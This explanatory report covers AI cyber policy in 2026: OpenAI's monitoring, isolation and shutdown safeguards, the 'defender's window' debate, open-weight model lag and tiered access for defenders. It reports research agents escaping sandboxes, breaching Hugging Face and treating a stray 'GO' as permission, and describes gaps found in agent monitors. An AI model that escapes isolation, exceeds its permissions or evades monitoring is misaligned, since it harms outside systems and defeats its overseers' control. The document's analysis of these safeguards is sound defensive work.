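OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. It also deactivated and encrypted Internal Model 1. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The incident was one reason. Another was that OpenAI had found early signs that its next model,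 Astra, might reach "Critical", the level above "High" on its scale of cyber capability.

OpenAI described its newer arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarizes that document. The table compares three of the main safeguards at each stage.

| Safeguard | In the July test | August 2026 | November 2026 |
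|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions | Not running on this test | Required for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Covers all activity by frontier research models and all internal use with tools |
| Isolation | No direct internet access, but a shared service with a connection | Stronger sandboxes, and controls meant to keep one breach from opening the internet | No live internet during training, and teams of models that try to break out |
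| Stopping a model | Staff had to notice the problem first | Staff are expected to pause the work unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Work pauses automatically if a model reaches the internet |

In August OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour. That response time would have been short enough in July, when the attack lasted days, but it may be too long for faster models. The November system cuts off a research model within 35 seconds of receiving the order to stop. It also stops the output if the control system fails, which is the safer choice.

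OpenAI estimated in August that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A competitor that skips the monitoring avoids that cost, which is a fairly good argument for requiring it by law.

OpenAI also changed its training so that automatic graders assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and reward the model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. The company is building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorized instructions, like the "GO" that one agent mistook for permission. It has set clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. Brockman says OpenAI also uses its own models to help secure its code.

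The measures were tested in September, when a research model escaped by using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The isolation had failed again within weeks of the repairs, but this time OpenAI found out from its own monitors rather than from a break-in at another company. It paused training and evaluation of its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to document their safety measures before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI eventually wants a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though it accepts that this is harder for AI.

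In October, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI described a system with several layers of checks and said it now monitored every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

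### Which proposals the incident supports

Monitoring has the best support. OpenAI had to reduce refusals to measure what its models could do, but it had no comparable reason to leave monitoring off, since a monitor that only raises an alarm wouldn't have affected the scores. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with the incident in mind, and it is easier to catch an attack that one has already studied. But the agents wrote quite openly about attacking outside systems, so a monitor built without knowledge of the incident would probably have caught them too.

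Stricter isolation would also have helped, since a single shared service connected the sandboxes to one another and to the internet. But the September escape shows that isolation can't be the only requirement, and OpenAI does not claim that its sandboxes are impossible to breach. If a rule required only a secure test environment, developers could repeat the July mistake of relying on isolation without monitoring activity inside the sandboxes.

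The effect of a reporting law would depend on what companies had to report. If the duty applied only after harm to someone else, OpenAI would have had nothing to report until 20 July, when it linked its agents to Hugging Face, and it disclosed this publicly the next day anyway. A duty to report any unauthorized internet access by a model under test would have applied in late May. Even an internal rule of that kind might have been enough if the report had reached the people who restarted the tests in July.

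Other companies also had to wait for details that would have helped them check their own systems. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. A day later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The technical report came out on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's confirmation. That was not slow for an investigation of that size, but other labs could have had the essentials sooner if the law had set a deadline for a short preliminary notice.

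California's lawsuit raises the harder question of whether a company should decide for itself what to disclose. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. In the complaint, Bonta alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet tested these allegations. But under the November arrangements, employees flag incidents for possible disclosure and disagreements go to OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group, so the decision stays inside the company unless a law requires otherwise. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission also planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

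The incident has much less to do with modernizing old defenses. Hugging Face is a technology company with AI-based detection and staff who could install a large model during an emergency, and the agents got in partly through previously unknown flaws. The exposed credentials do support OpenAI's point about weak access controls, and SANS Internet Storm Center counts credentials and isolation among the old lessons of the case. But the incident doesn't show how a hospital with outdated software would fare, or how much it would benefit from public money.

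The incident is also a poor guide to the duties of inference providers, deployers and users, because OpenAI filled all of those roles itself. No criminals took part. The agents' success makes it more plausible that criminals could do the same with similar models, as OpenAI warns, but it doesn't show how soon criminals will get such models.

The British case is more relevant to public institutions, because OpenAI wants governments to have stronger bodies that can test models, and the UK institute's accident happened during such a test. A public tester that switches off a model's safeguards needs the same isolation and monitoring as a lab, so any law that imposes these duties on developers should also cover government testers.

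## The claim that defenders have a temporary advantage

The Hugging Face break-in showed what a group of capable agents can do. Whether governments need to hurry depends on when criminals will have similar agents and how much defenders can do before then.

Brockman makes the fullest case for hurrying in his August essay on the defender's window. Neither he nor the blueprint sets the argument out in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

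1. Trusted defenders get the models with the strongest cyber abilities before attackers do.
2. Within months, attackers will have models of similar ability, mainly because other companies publish open-weight ones.
3. Defenders can use the head start to find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit.
4. So security work done now prevents more harm than the same work done later.

A lot depends on whether defenders use the head start. A hospital that gets a strong model in September but doesn't install the resulting patches until March has probably let attackers catch up.

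OpenAI uses "defender's window" in two ways. The web page introducing the blueprint describes the window as lasting until advanced offensive capabilities become widely available, so its length depends only on how fast they spread. *Defense Factory*, OpenAI's description of its automated system for finding and fixing flaws in its own software, has a graph with separate curves for frontier models, widely available models and the defenses already in place, and the window is the gap between those defenses and the widely available models. By this definition, the window depends on each organization's defenses, so a hospital with no new defenses may have no window at all, while the window never closes for one that keeps up with the frontier. OpenAI notes that the curves are illustrations, not measurements or forecasts.

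The graph's definition is more useful to a government because attackers might be months behind the best labs while most of the country's hospitals have gained nothing from that lead.

### Early access for defenders

OpenAI gives some defenders stronger tools first. In August, days after delaying Astra's release, it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a stronger model, again for members of the company's Daybreak program, trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets.

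The claim is true of the defenders whom OpenAI admits, though people disagree about whom it should admit, and less true of everyone else. Axios reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models, as Hugging Face's responders had in July.

Attackers can open accounts for public models too, but Saxe thinks they are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because the companies have teams that watch for abuse and block it. If he is right, ordinary customers also have some lead over attackers, even without a special program.

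A more serious problem is that attackers may not need the best model. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, warned in April that "even capable mid-tier systems can provide meaningful operational advantage", according to Help Net Security. A thief who wants patients' appointments needs a model that can find a missing check or try a factory password, and such models are already easy to get. The head start matters mainly for attacks that require frontier ability, such as combining several unknown flaws to get through a well-defended network. Banks and grid operators have good reason to fear those attacks, but someone attacking the hospital has easier ways in to try first.

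### How far behind open-weight models are

In its April plan, OpenAI already thought a few developers were unlikely to keep frontier cyber capability to themselves. The usual way to estimate how quickly that capability will spread is to compare open-weight models with closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

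The lag also grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Raschka gives lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, which don't form a clear trend.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure by a different method. It uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates about four months. In Mozilla's figures, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A 4.4-month lead is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^0.8).

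Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This estimate deserves little weight because small errors in either rate would change it a lot, but it is a reason not to assume that the lag will stay the same.

These estimates cover only models that the public can use, so a defender with early access to an unreleased model may have a longer lead than 93 days. Benchmarks also become outdated, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring models from different years with a single set of tests. They write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it in January 2025, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. A lag of three or four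 months may therefore give less protection today than it did in 2025, because the model that arrives at the end of it is good enough to use.

The estimates also measure general ability, not hacking. Moonshot has published a more relevant measure. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported for Reuters in October that the company had deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed security-related material from the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises. It then tested the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in a controlled environment. The model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without these measures.

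The weakening doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept most of its improvement over the previous one. The previous model had scored only 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new one scored 81% instead of 90.5%, so it kept 48 of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained, or about five sixths.

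The second description is more relevant to an attacker, who can move on to another hospital when an attempt fails. The effect is probably also small because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill. A model that can add a missing check to a booking system can often detect that the check is missing. Anyone with the weights can also add security material back by retraining the model. Saxe points out that this could make an open-weight model more useful to attackers than a closed one.

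InternetUA reports that Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capability. If other developers did the same, they would be choosing to keep open-weight models behind closed ones in hacking, though perhaps only a little behind. Moonshot also argues that open weights help defense by letting more organizations check their own software, as they did for Hugging Face in July.

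"Window" would be a slightly misleading word if the lag were steady. If open-weight models stayed 90 days behind for years, defenders would have about 90 days with each new generation of models before attackers had its equal. Defenders would have to use that lead again with each generation, and it wouldn't close on any particular date. There would be a single deadline only if attacks became much worse once everybody had models above a certain level of ability.

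OpenAI seems to have such a threshold in mind but hasn't said where it is. OpenAI states on its *Defense Factory* page that agents can already misuse open-weight models to run long cyber operations. If so, much of the dangerous ability has already spread, and the repeated lead better describes the advantage defenders have left.

### The speed of attacks

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that groups linked to China had exploited critical vulnerabilities within 24 hours of the publication of a proof of concept, a working demonstration that a flaw is real. In the full *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, CrowdStrike adds that between January and June, 88% of the exploitation it observed for flaws with a public proof of concept took place within 48 hours of publication.

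The 88% figure is a share of the exploitation that CrowdStrike saw, so it doesn't mean that attackers use 88% of published exploits within two days. If attackers ignored ninety out of a hundred published exploits, the figure would cover only the other ten. The period may also make attackers look slightly faster than they are, because an exploit published on 20 June could be counted only if somebody used it within ten days. Even so, attackers are clearly quick to exploit the flaws they do choose.

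Raieste and colleagues cite an older series in which the average time between a flaw becoming public and its first exploitation fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days by 2023. Most of that fall came before AI models were very good at writing exploits, as GPT-5's low capture-the-flag score in August 2025 suggests. Attackers must have sped up mainly by other means, such as better tools and a larger market for them. AI may well explain the more recent drop from days to hours. But CrowdStrike's figure counts from when an exploit appears and the older series counts from when the flaw becomes public, so the two can't be joined into a single curve.

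CrowdStrike's totals also don't settle whether attacks are growing faster. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes that earlier editions counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, while the 2026 edition adds automated attacks. CrowdStrike considers this more accurate, and it probably is, but it means the new totals can't be compared directly with the previous edition's in the year when that comparison would be most useful.

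In its annual security report, from October, Microsoft says AI has cut from days to minutes the time attackers need after a break-in to find passwords, move between machines and take data (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). Exploitation of public-facing applications, like the hospital's booking site, rose from 15% to 24% of incidents in a year. Microsoft thinks this rise is probably linked to attackers using AI to find flaws. Because these figures are shares of incidents, part of the rise could come from other kinds of attack becoming less common.

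### Days exposed, with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows what these speeds mean for a hospital. Start the clock on the day when the software's maker publishes a patch and the flaw becomes public. Then

days exposed = days until the hospital patches − days until attackers have a working exploit.

If the hospital patches first, the answer is zero. All the numbers in the table are invented.

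| Who uses AI | Days until the hospital patches | Days until attackers have an exploit | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Only the attackers | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| Only the hospital | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Both | 12 | 1 | 11 |

When both use AI, the attackers become ten times as fast, going from 10 days to 1, while the hospital becomes only two and a half times as fast, going from 30 days to 12. The hospital's exposure still falls from 20 days to 11, because it saves 18 days and the attackers save 9.

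This asymmetry favors defenders in the long run. Once attackers have an exploit within a day, they can gain at most one more day by getting faster, while the hospital can gain eleven. If real attackers are about as quick as CrowdStrike's figure suggests, nearly all of the remaining exposure to known flaws depends on how long organizations take to patch. That supports OpenAI's request for modernized defenses, whether or not defenders have a head start.

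But the result depends on AI shortening the slow part of the hospital's work. If AI helps technicians read about the patch but not test it against the ward lists, patching might still take 28 days instead of 30. With attackers ready after one day, the hospital would be exposed for 27 days, leaving it worse off than before anyone had AI.

Zero-days make the second number negative because attackers start using the flaw before a patch exists. Suppose they start 20 days before the patch comes out, and the hospital installs it 12 days after. The hospital is exposed for 12 − (−20), or 32 days. Early access to strong models could help most with zero-days. If the maker's own testers had found the flaw before any attacker did, the hospital would have been exposed for 11 days at most. In the summary of its *Global Threat Report*, CrowdStrike (2026) counted 42% more zero-days exploited before public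 disclosure in 2025 than in the year before.

The hospital could be exposed for fewer days and still be in more danger, because AI also makes each attempt cheaper. Suppose that on each exposed day the hospital has a 0.5% chance of a break-in that loses patients' records. Over 20 days, the risk is about 9.5%. If cheap agents triple the daily chance to 1.5%, the risk rises to about 15%, even if the hospital is exposed for only 11 days.

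### Saxe's case for wide access

Saxe agrees that AI can favor defenders, but he doesn't think the advantage depends on keeping strong models from the public. He points out that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software under attack and can check it before release.

These advantages are real, but they mostly belong to the companies that make software. The company that makes a hospital's booking system can use AI to search its code for flaws before releasing a new version, and every hospital that installs that version benefits. The hospital itself has a few technicians and no spare chips, so it benefits from other defenders' computing power only if someone shares the results.

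Saxe also argues that defenders have more reason to adopt AI quickly because they are losing, while skilled, well-funded attackers can already get into any organization they choose, so AI adds little for them. The point about skilled attackers seems right, but it leaves out unskilled ones, who may gain the most. As for defenders, hospitals have had good reasons to patch faster for decades but have lacked the staff and time.

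Saxe's evidence is that attackers have had AI for phishing and other deception for several years without transforming their operations. On 1 July, ten days before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, he wrote that the huge break implied by supporters of restriction should already have come but had not. Microsoft has since said that attackers are beginning to move to fully autonomous attacks, citing JadePuffer, a campaign identified in July. But Coker reports that Microsoft also found that none of the AI-assisted methods it had seen were new. Saxe's view therefore still describes attackers' methods fairly well, but it describes the speed and frequency of their attacks less well.

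Saxe would offer frontier cyber capabilities widely in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also wants American labs to publish stronger open-weight models, because he fears that Chinese models will otherwise run commands on most companies' servers. He admits that this would make attackers more capable where nobody can monitor them, but he considers that the smaller risk. He also doubts that the United States and China could cooperate well enough to stop these capabilities from spreading anyway. Moonshot's decision is some evidence against that doubt, since a Chinese company held something back without a treaty, though at 81% it didn't hold back very much.

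For closed models, the disagreement with OpenAI depends on whether monitoring can catch misuse without checking who the users are. If it can, restricted access mostly slows down honest testers, but if not, wide access would end defenders' lead over attackers on the day of each release.

### The case that attackers are already ahead

Raieste and colleagues think AI has shifted the economics against the defender. They compare 2018, when each additional attack took months of expert work, with 2026, when it takes hours of computing. Attackers who once chose a few targets carefully can now try many at once, and a broader group of criminals can do work that once required an elite unit. They write that protecting each additional system still takes the defender about as much work as the last, so a country that tries to match its attackers' spending will lose.

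Mistakes are also more serious for defenders than for attackers. A failed attack wastes a little computing power, but a bad patch can shut down a hospital's booking desk. Defenders have to stay within the law, too.

Brockman would reply that AI also reduces the work of defending each system. After the July incident, he asked ChatGPT, running the public GPT-5.6 Sol, to examine his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, many of them probably not exploitable alone, and fixed them over the next hour. It could do this because Brockman gave it access to his control panels, which an attacker would not have at the start. Still, a simple website whose only owner runs an AI company is about as easy a case as one could pick. A hospital is harder because it has old machines, outside suppliers and patients who depend on its systems staying up.

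Brockman also hopes for a more lasting change as developers train models to write extremely secure code and prove mathematically that programs are safe. If that works, defense would cost less because software would have fewer flaws from the start, and the straight line would bend. The Estonian group's argument is stronger for software that hospitals already run, because nobody will rewrite it soon.

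Some security companies deny that defenders have the lead now. According to Coker, Microsoft's report describes attackers as gaining the advantages of AI first, with defenders under pressure to close the gap. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries*, reports a similar warning from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, that attackers' use of AI was outpacing modern defenses. Unit 42 gave this warning even though the company had the head start that the window argument relies on, having spent months in both OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a comparable access program.

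Commercial interests don't explain the disagreement, because OpenAI and the two security companies would all profit from either account. All three sell security products and do well when customers are worried. CPO Magazine calls OpenAI perhaps the most directly responsible for the change OpenAI warns about.

A better explanation is that they are describing different defenders. A large software maker with early access can be ahead of attackers while a typical hospital falls further behind. Much of the weakness that attackers exploit is also old. Coker quotes Microsoft on weaknesses in accounts and logins: "Most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI." The main fault is accounts with too much permanent access. The hospital could fix that without a frontier model, and could have done so ten years ago.

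Governments would have to act quickly on either view, so the dispute mainly affects what they should fund. If defenders are ahead, the money is best spent using the strongest models to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers catch up, but if attackers are ahead, more of it should go to limiting the damage. Raieste and colleagues propose that a state choose the few functions that must not fail, rehearse a fallback for each, and give defenders legal authority in advance so that they can act within hours. They aim to make attacks survivable, since no country will stop them all.

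The evidence so far favors a mixture, in which the hospital puts its share mostly toward basic repairs and practicing how to book patients on paper. The software's maker is better suited to search for unknown flaws.

### Measuring the window

Finding out whether defenders' lead over attackers is growing would require repeating Raschka's comparison on hacking tasks. The new comparison should use open-weight models retrained on security material, because attackers can retrain them too. If the lag shrank from one release to the next, defenders would be losing their advantage, regardless of the models' general scores.

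Measuring the defenders' side requires figures on how long ordinary organizations take to install patches, especially the slowest ones. The measures of progress in OpenAI's August letter, such as the number of organizations protected, are also useful, but they leave out the attackers' speed. In the invented example, a hospital could cut its patching time from 30 days to 25 and still see its exposure rise from 20 days to 24 if attackers meanwhile cut their time from ten days to one.

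It would also help to know who finds serious flaws first. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) cites CrowdStrike's August report that the number of published vulnerabilities grew by 62% in a year. This probably means both that defenders are finding more flaws and that technicians have more patches to install. The 42% rise in zero-days exploited before disclosure looks less alarming beside that growth. The two figures cover different periods, but if they covered the same one, the share of flaws that attackers reached first would have fallen by about an eighth, even though the number rose. Yearly counts of both, made with the same method each year, would be better evidence about the claimed advantage than either figure alone.

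Brockman expected an open-weight model due at the end of August to speed up attacks significantly. Security companies could test this by comparing exploitation in the weeks before and after each such release. If it doesn't rise, attackers are probably getting what they need from older models or from methods that don't involve AI, and the lag between open and closed models would be a poor guide to how much time defenders have.

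## How defenders get access to restricted models

Giving defenders a head start requires deciding who counts as a defender. OpenAI makes that decision for its own models through Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that gives vetted users access to less restricted models. It now runs the program under the name Daybreak.

### From a pilot to two tiers

OpenAI launched the program on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called it the company's first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole attack, but it took precautions in case it could.

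At first, OpenAI offered an identity check for people doing riskier security work and an invitation-only level for researchers who needed even more permissive models. It barred everyone in the program from stealing data, creating or spreading malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission. It also set aside $10 million in credits for using its models, meant for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

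OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists the first four recipients: Socket and Semgrep, which work on the security of software components, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which research vulnerabilities. The same April post lists 17 organizations that had joined the access program. Eight are banks or investment firms, most of the others sell technology or security services, and none is a hospital or water utility. OpenAI reasonably wanted to learn from experienced users before widening access, but this meant that the first organizations to benefit already had security teams.

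OpenAI also gave its restricted model of the time, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute to test its abilities and safeguards. One use of the model was working out what software does when the source code isn't available. TechInformed reports that OpenAI was by then extending the access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers could ask for a higher tier if they gave further proof that they worked in cyber defense, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

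Willison (2026) called the announcement "difficult to follow" in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*. The rules have not become simpler since. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Its help page now lists twelve models, with conditions that vary by tier.

### What each tier unlocks

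The table gives the main rules at the end of November 2026, from OpenAI's help page. "Standard" is what a customer gets without approval.

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any customer | Approved individuals and organizations | Approved organizations |
| Typical work | Reviewing code, planning for threats, patching | Analyzing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Authorized attack tests, controlled research on vulnerabilities |
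| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models | Usual refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models | Usual refusals | Usual refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access after a separate approval |

As an exception, Blue users who work inside an organization approved for Red can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, but not from GPT-6.2.

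An independent researcher with Blue approval therefore gets the same refusals from the newest general models as any other customer. OpenAI says it is working to change this for Astra. The window argument starts from the claim that trusted defenders get the strongest cyber abilities first. For now, that is true mainly for organizations with Red approval.

Suppose the hospital wants its tester to use Daybreak Blue on the booking system. It would go through these steps:

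1. Anyone at the hospital can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. The hospital describes its security staff, the work it has in mind and the account it will use.
2. OpenAI reviews the hospital's identity, the intended use and the risks. It also considers how far the applicant could strengthen security for others. Buying a subscription doesn't guarantee approval.
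3. The administrator turns on access for selected staff or for a particular internal project. The assistant that patients use on the website must stay outside it, because OpenAI forbids using Daybreak in anything offered to customers.
4. The tester switches Daybreak on for the request. It is off by default, so a tester who forgets will meet the usual refusals.

The hospital may test systems that it owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. It runs the booking system, so it may look for the missing check there, but not on the laboratory's website.

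Individuals follow a different route. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the program. They also go through a government ID check and a "know-your-customer" check like those at banks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Willison reported in April that an outside company, Persona, processes the photo of the ID. The check can establish someone's identity fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence of what they intend to do, since a dishonest person can have a genuine passport.

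For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires organizations using its programming interface to list the network addresses from which they will send requests. A thief who copied an organization's access key would then be unable to use it from an address outside the list.

### Monitoring and lost access

Approved users are still monitored. Even in Daybreak Red, OpenAI may stop or reroute a request that looks like offensive cyber activity or is too ambiguous, and the model may also refuse it.

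Individuals lose approval if they turn off the extra account protection that OpenAI requires or no longer have a suitable hardware key. OpenAI can also withdraw access under its rules against abuse. Someone who has fixed a problem with their account security must pass the identity check again, and approval isn't guaranteed. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule or explain a failed check.

In August, some researchers lost their access without knowingly breaking any rule. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one of them reports that Daybreak Blue stopped working after more than a month of use. OpenAI asked for a new identity check, which returned a result of ineligible, and support staff said they could not change it. Another user reported losing access on 19 August, though it had worked normally the day before.

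OpenAI has confirmed the withdrawals on its troubleshooting page, explaining that it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It calls this "our error". The page doesn't include the number of people affected.

It is unclear from the apology what the error was. The faulty process may have approved people who should have failed, in which case OpenAI was right to remove them, though late. Or it may have removed qualified people by mistake. The forum posts fit both explanations, because someone OpenAI had approved in error would also fail a second check.

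A researcher could lose access to a working tool overnight and have nobody to appeal to. OpenAI has good reason to keep the details of its checks secret, since they would help an impostor. But it could have a person review disputed cases without revealing those details, and give researchers with a clean record a few weeks' notice before removing their access. For now, researchers it has excluded can use the standard models to review and patch code, or turn to an open-weight model. Saxe's proposal to offer cyber capabilities widely and rely on monitoring would avoid most of these exclusions, but it would also let in more attackers.

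Honest users may also get access too late. Incident response is now a listed use of Daybreak Blue, so Hugging Face's responders, whose requests commercial models refused in July, could have applied for access if it had been listed then. But an organization that applies during a break-in may have to wait for the review. Access, like the spare model that Hugging Face recommends, is much more useful if the organization arranges it beforehand.

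### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic divides access more simply. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is for general use and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

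This is a considerable change from the spring, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in Project Glasswing and, as TechInformed reported, did not plan to make it generally available. Restricted access does the most good when the few who have it maintain software that many others use. Gülen (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Daybreak to rival Anthropic in AI cybersecurity race* that Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Everyone who updated the browser benefited without using Claude themselves.

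In November Anthropic still restricted the more permissive version, but it sold the same underlying model with safeguards to everyone else. OpenAI does much the same with its general models, whose refusals depend on the customer's tier. It also trains separate cyber models such as GPT-6 Cyber, which Standard and Blue customers can't use.

An attacker who found a reliable way around Fable's safeguards would have roughly the abilities of Mythos, while one who got around the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra would still not have GPT-6 Cyber. But OpenAI has rated Astra as "Critical", so the separate model gives less protection than it seems to. In both cases, the safeguards on the public version matter at least as much as the vetting for the restricted one.

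Anthropic's stated route to Mythos is for organizations, so an independent researcher would probably need an employer or a sponsor. An ordinary hospital probably wouldn't qualify because it isn't in cybersecurity or biomedical research, although a university hospital might be. The ordinary hospital could use Fable or hire a security firm that has Mythos. OpenAI's Blue tier is nominally open to both the researcher and the hospital.

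### Subsidies for utilities and small organizations

A town's water utility could be approved to use a restricted model and still have nobody to run it. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the money, staff and time for security. OpenAI's first $10 million went to teams that were already good at finding flaws. In September it promised $1 billion through Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, mainly for organizations with limited security resources.

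The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the $1 billion consists of credits, access and training rather than cash. If 20,000 organizations shared it equally, each would get $50,000 worth, which could pay for a lot of searching through old code.

OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which provides shared defenses to thousands of American public bodies, including hospitals, schools and utilities. An initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders gets Daybreak and practical help checking findings, deciding which matter most and organizing repairs. This training may be the most valuable part for a utility that has nobody to run the model and has never handled a vulnerability report.

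OpenAI had already tried something similar on a smaller scale. After attacks on American water systems, it offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help. By its account, teams used this support to review code and settings, write patches and confirm that they worked, all without interrupting water service. This is encouraging because utilities often can't shut down for repairs, but OpenAI doesn't say how many flaws or systems were involved.

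Security companies that partner with OpenAI can reach organizations that would never apply for access themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how these partners build the restricted models into products their customers already use. By September there were more than 35 such products and services. A hospital might benefit through its existing security contractor without learning about access tiers.

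Regulation can also limit how much electricity companies recover from customers for spending on technology, as Mak (2026) explains in *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*. Free credits avoid this problem for six months. If a utility then has to pay the normal price, a regulator may have to approve passing the cost on to customers, so any utility planning to rely on the service ought to ask about this before the credits run out.

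OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, from 2 November, describes a plan to work with utilities so that the company's future data centers use less power when the grid is under strain, which could help prevent shortages. Despite its name, the program doesn't give anyone access to a cyber model. OpenAI's cyber work with grid operators is part of Daybreak.

### The August open letter

A week before announcing the $1 billion, OpenAI published its open letter on cyber defense, which it says more than 150 organizations supported. In the letter, OpenAI asks governments to expand trusted access programs faster, especially for suppliers of critical infrastructure. It also recommends that organizations use cheaper models for most of their systems and keep frontier models for the hardest problems. This advice is sensible and goes slightly against OpenAI's interest in selling frontier models,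 though it sells cheaper ones too.

OpenAI and its supporters set no deadlines and pledged no specific sum. They wrote that frontier AI companies should provide "significant funding", but a company could claim to have done so with almost any amount. An organization could sign and do nothing, and nobody could show that it had broken a commitment.

A text that 150 organizations have to agree on will always be fairly vague, and many might not have signed if each had been asked for a figure. OpenAI also made its own commitment within days, but that binds only OpenAI. The letter would be more convincing if each supporter had separately published one thing it would do by a certain date, such as a security company promising free help to fifty water utilities by March.

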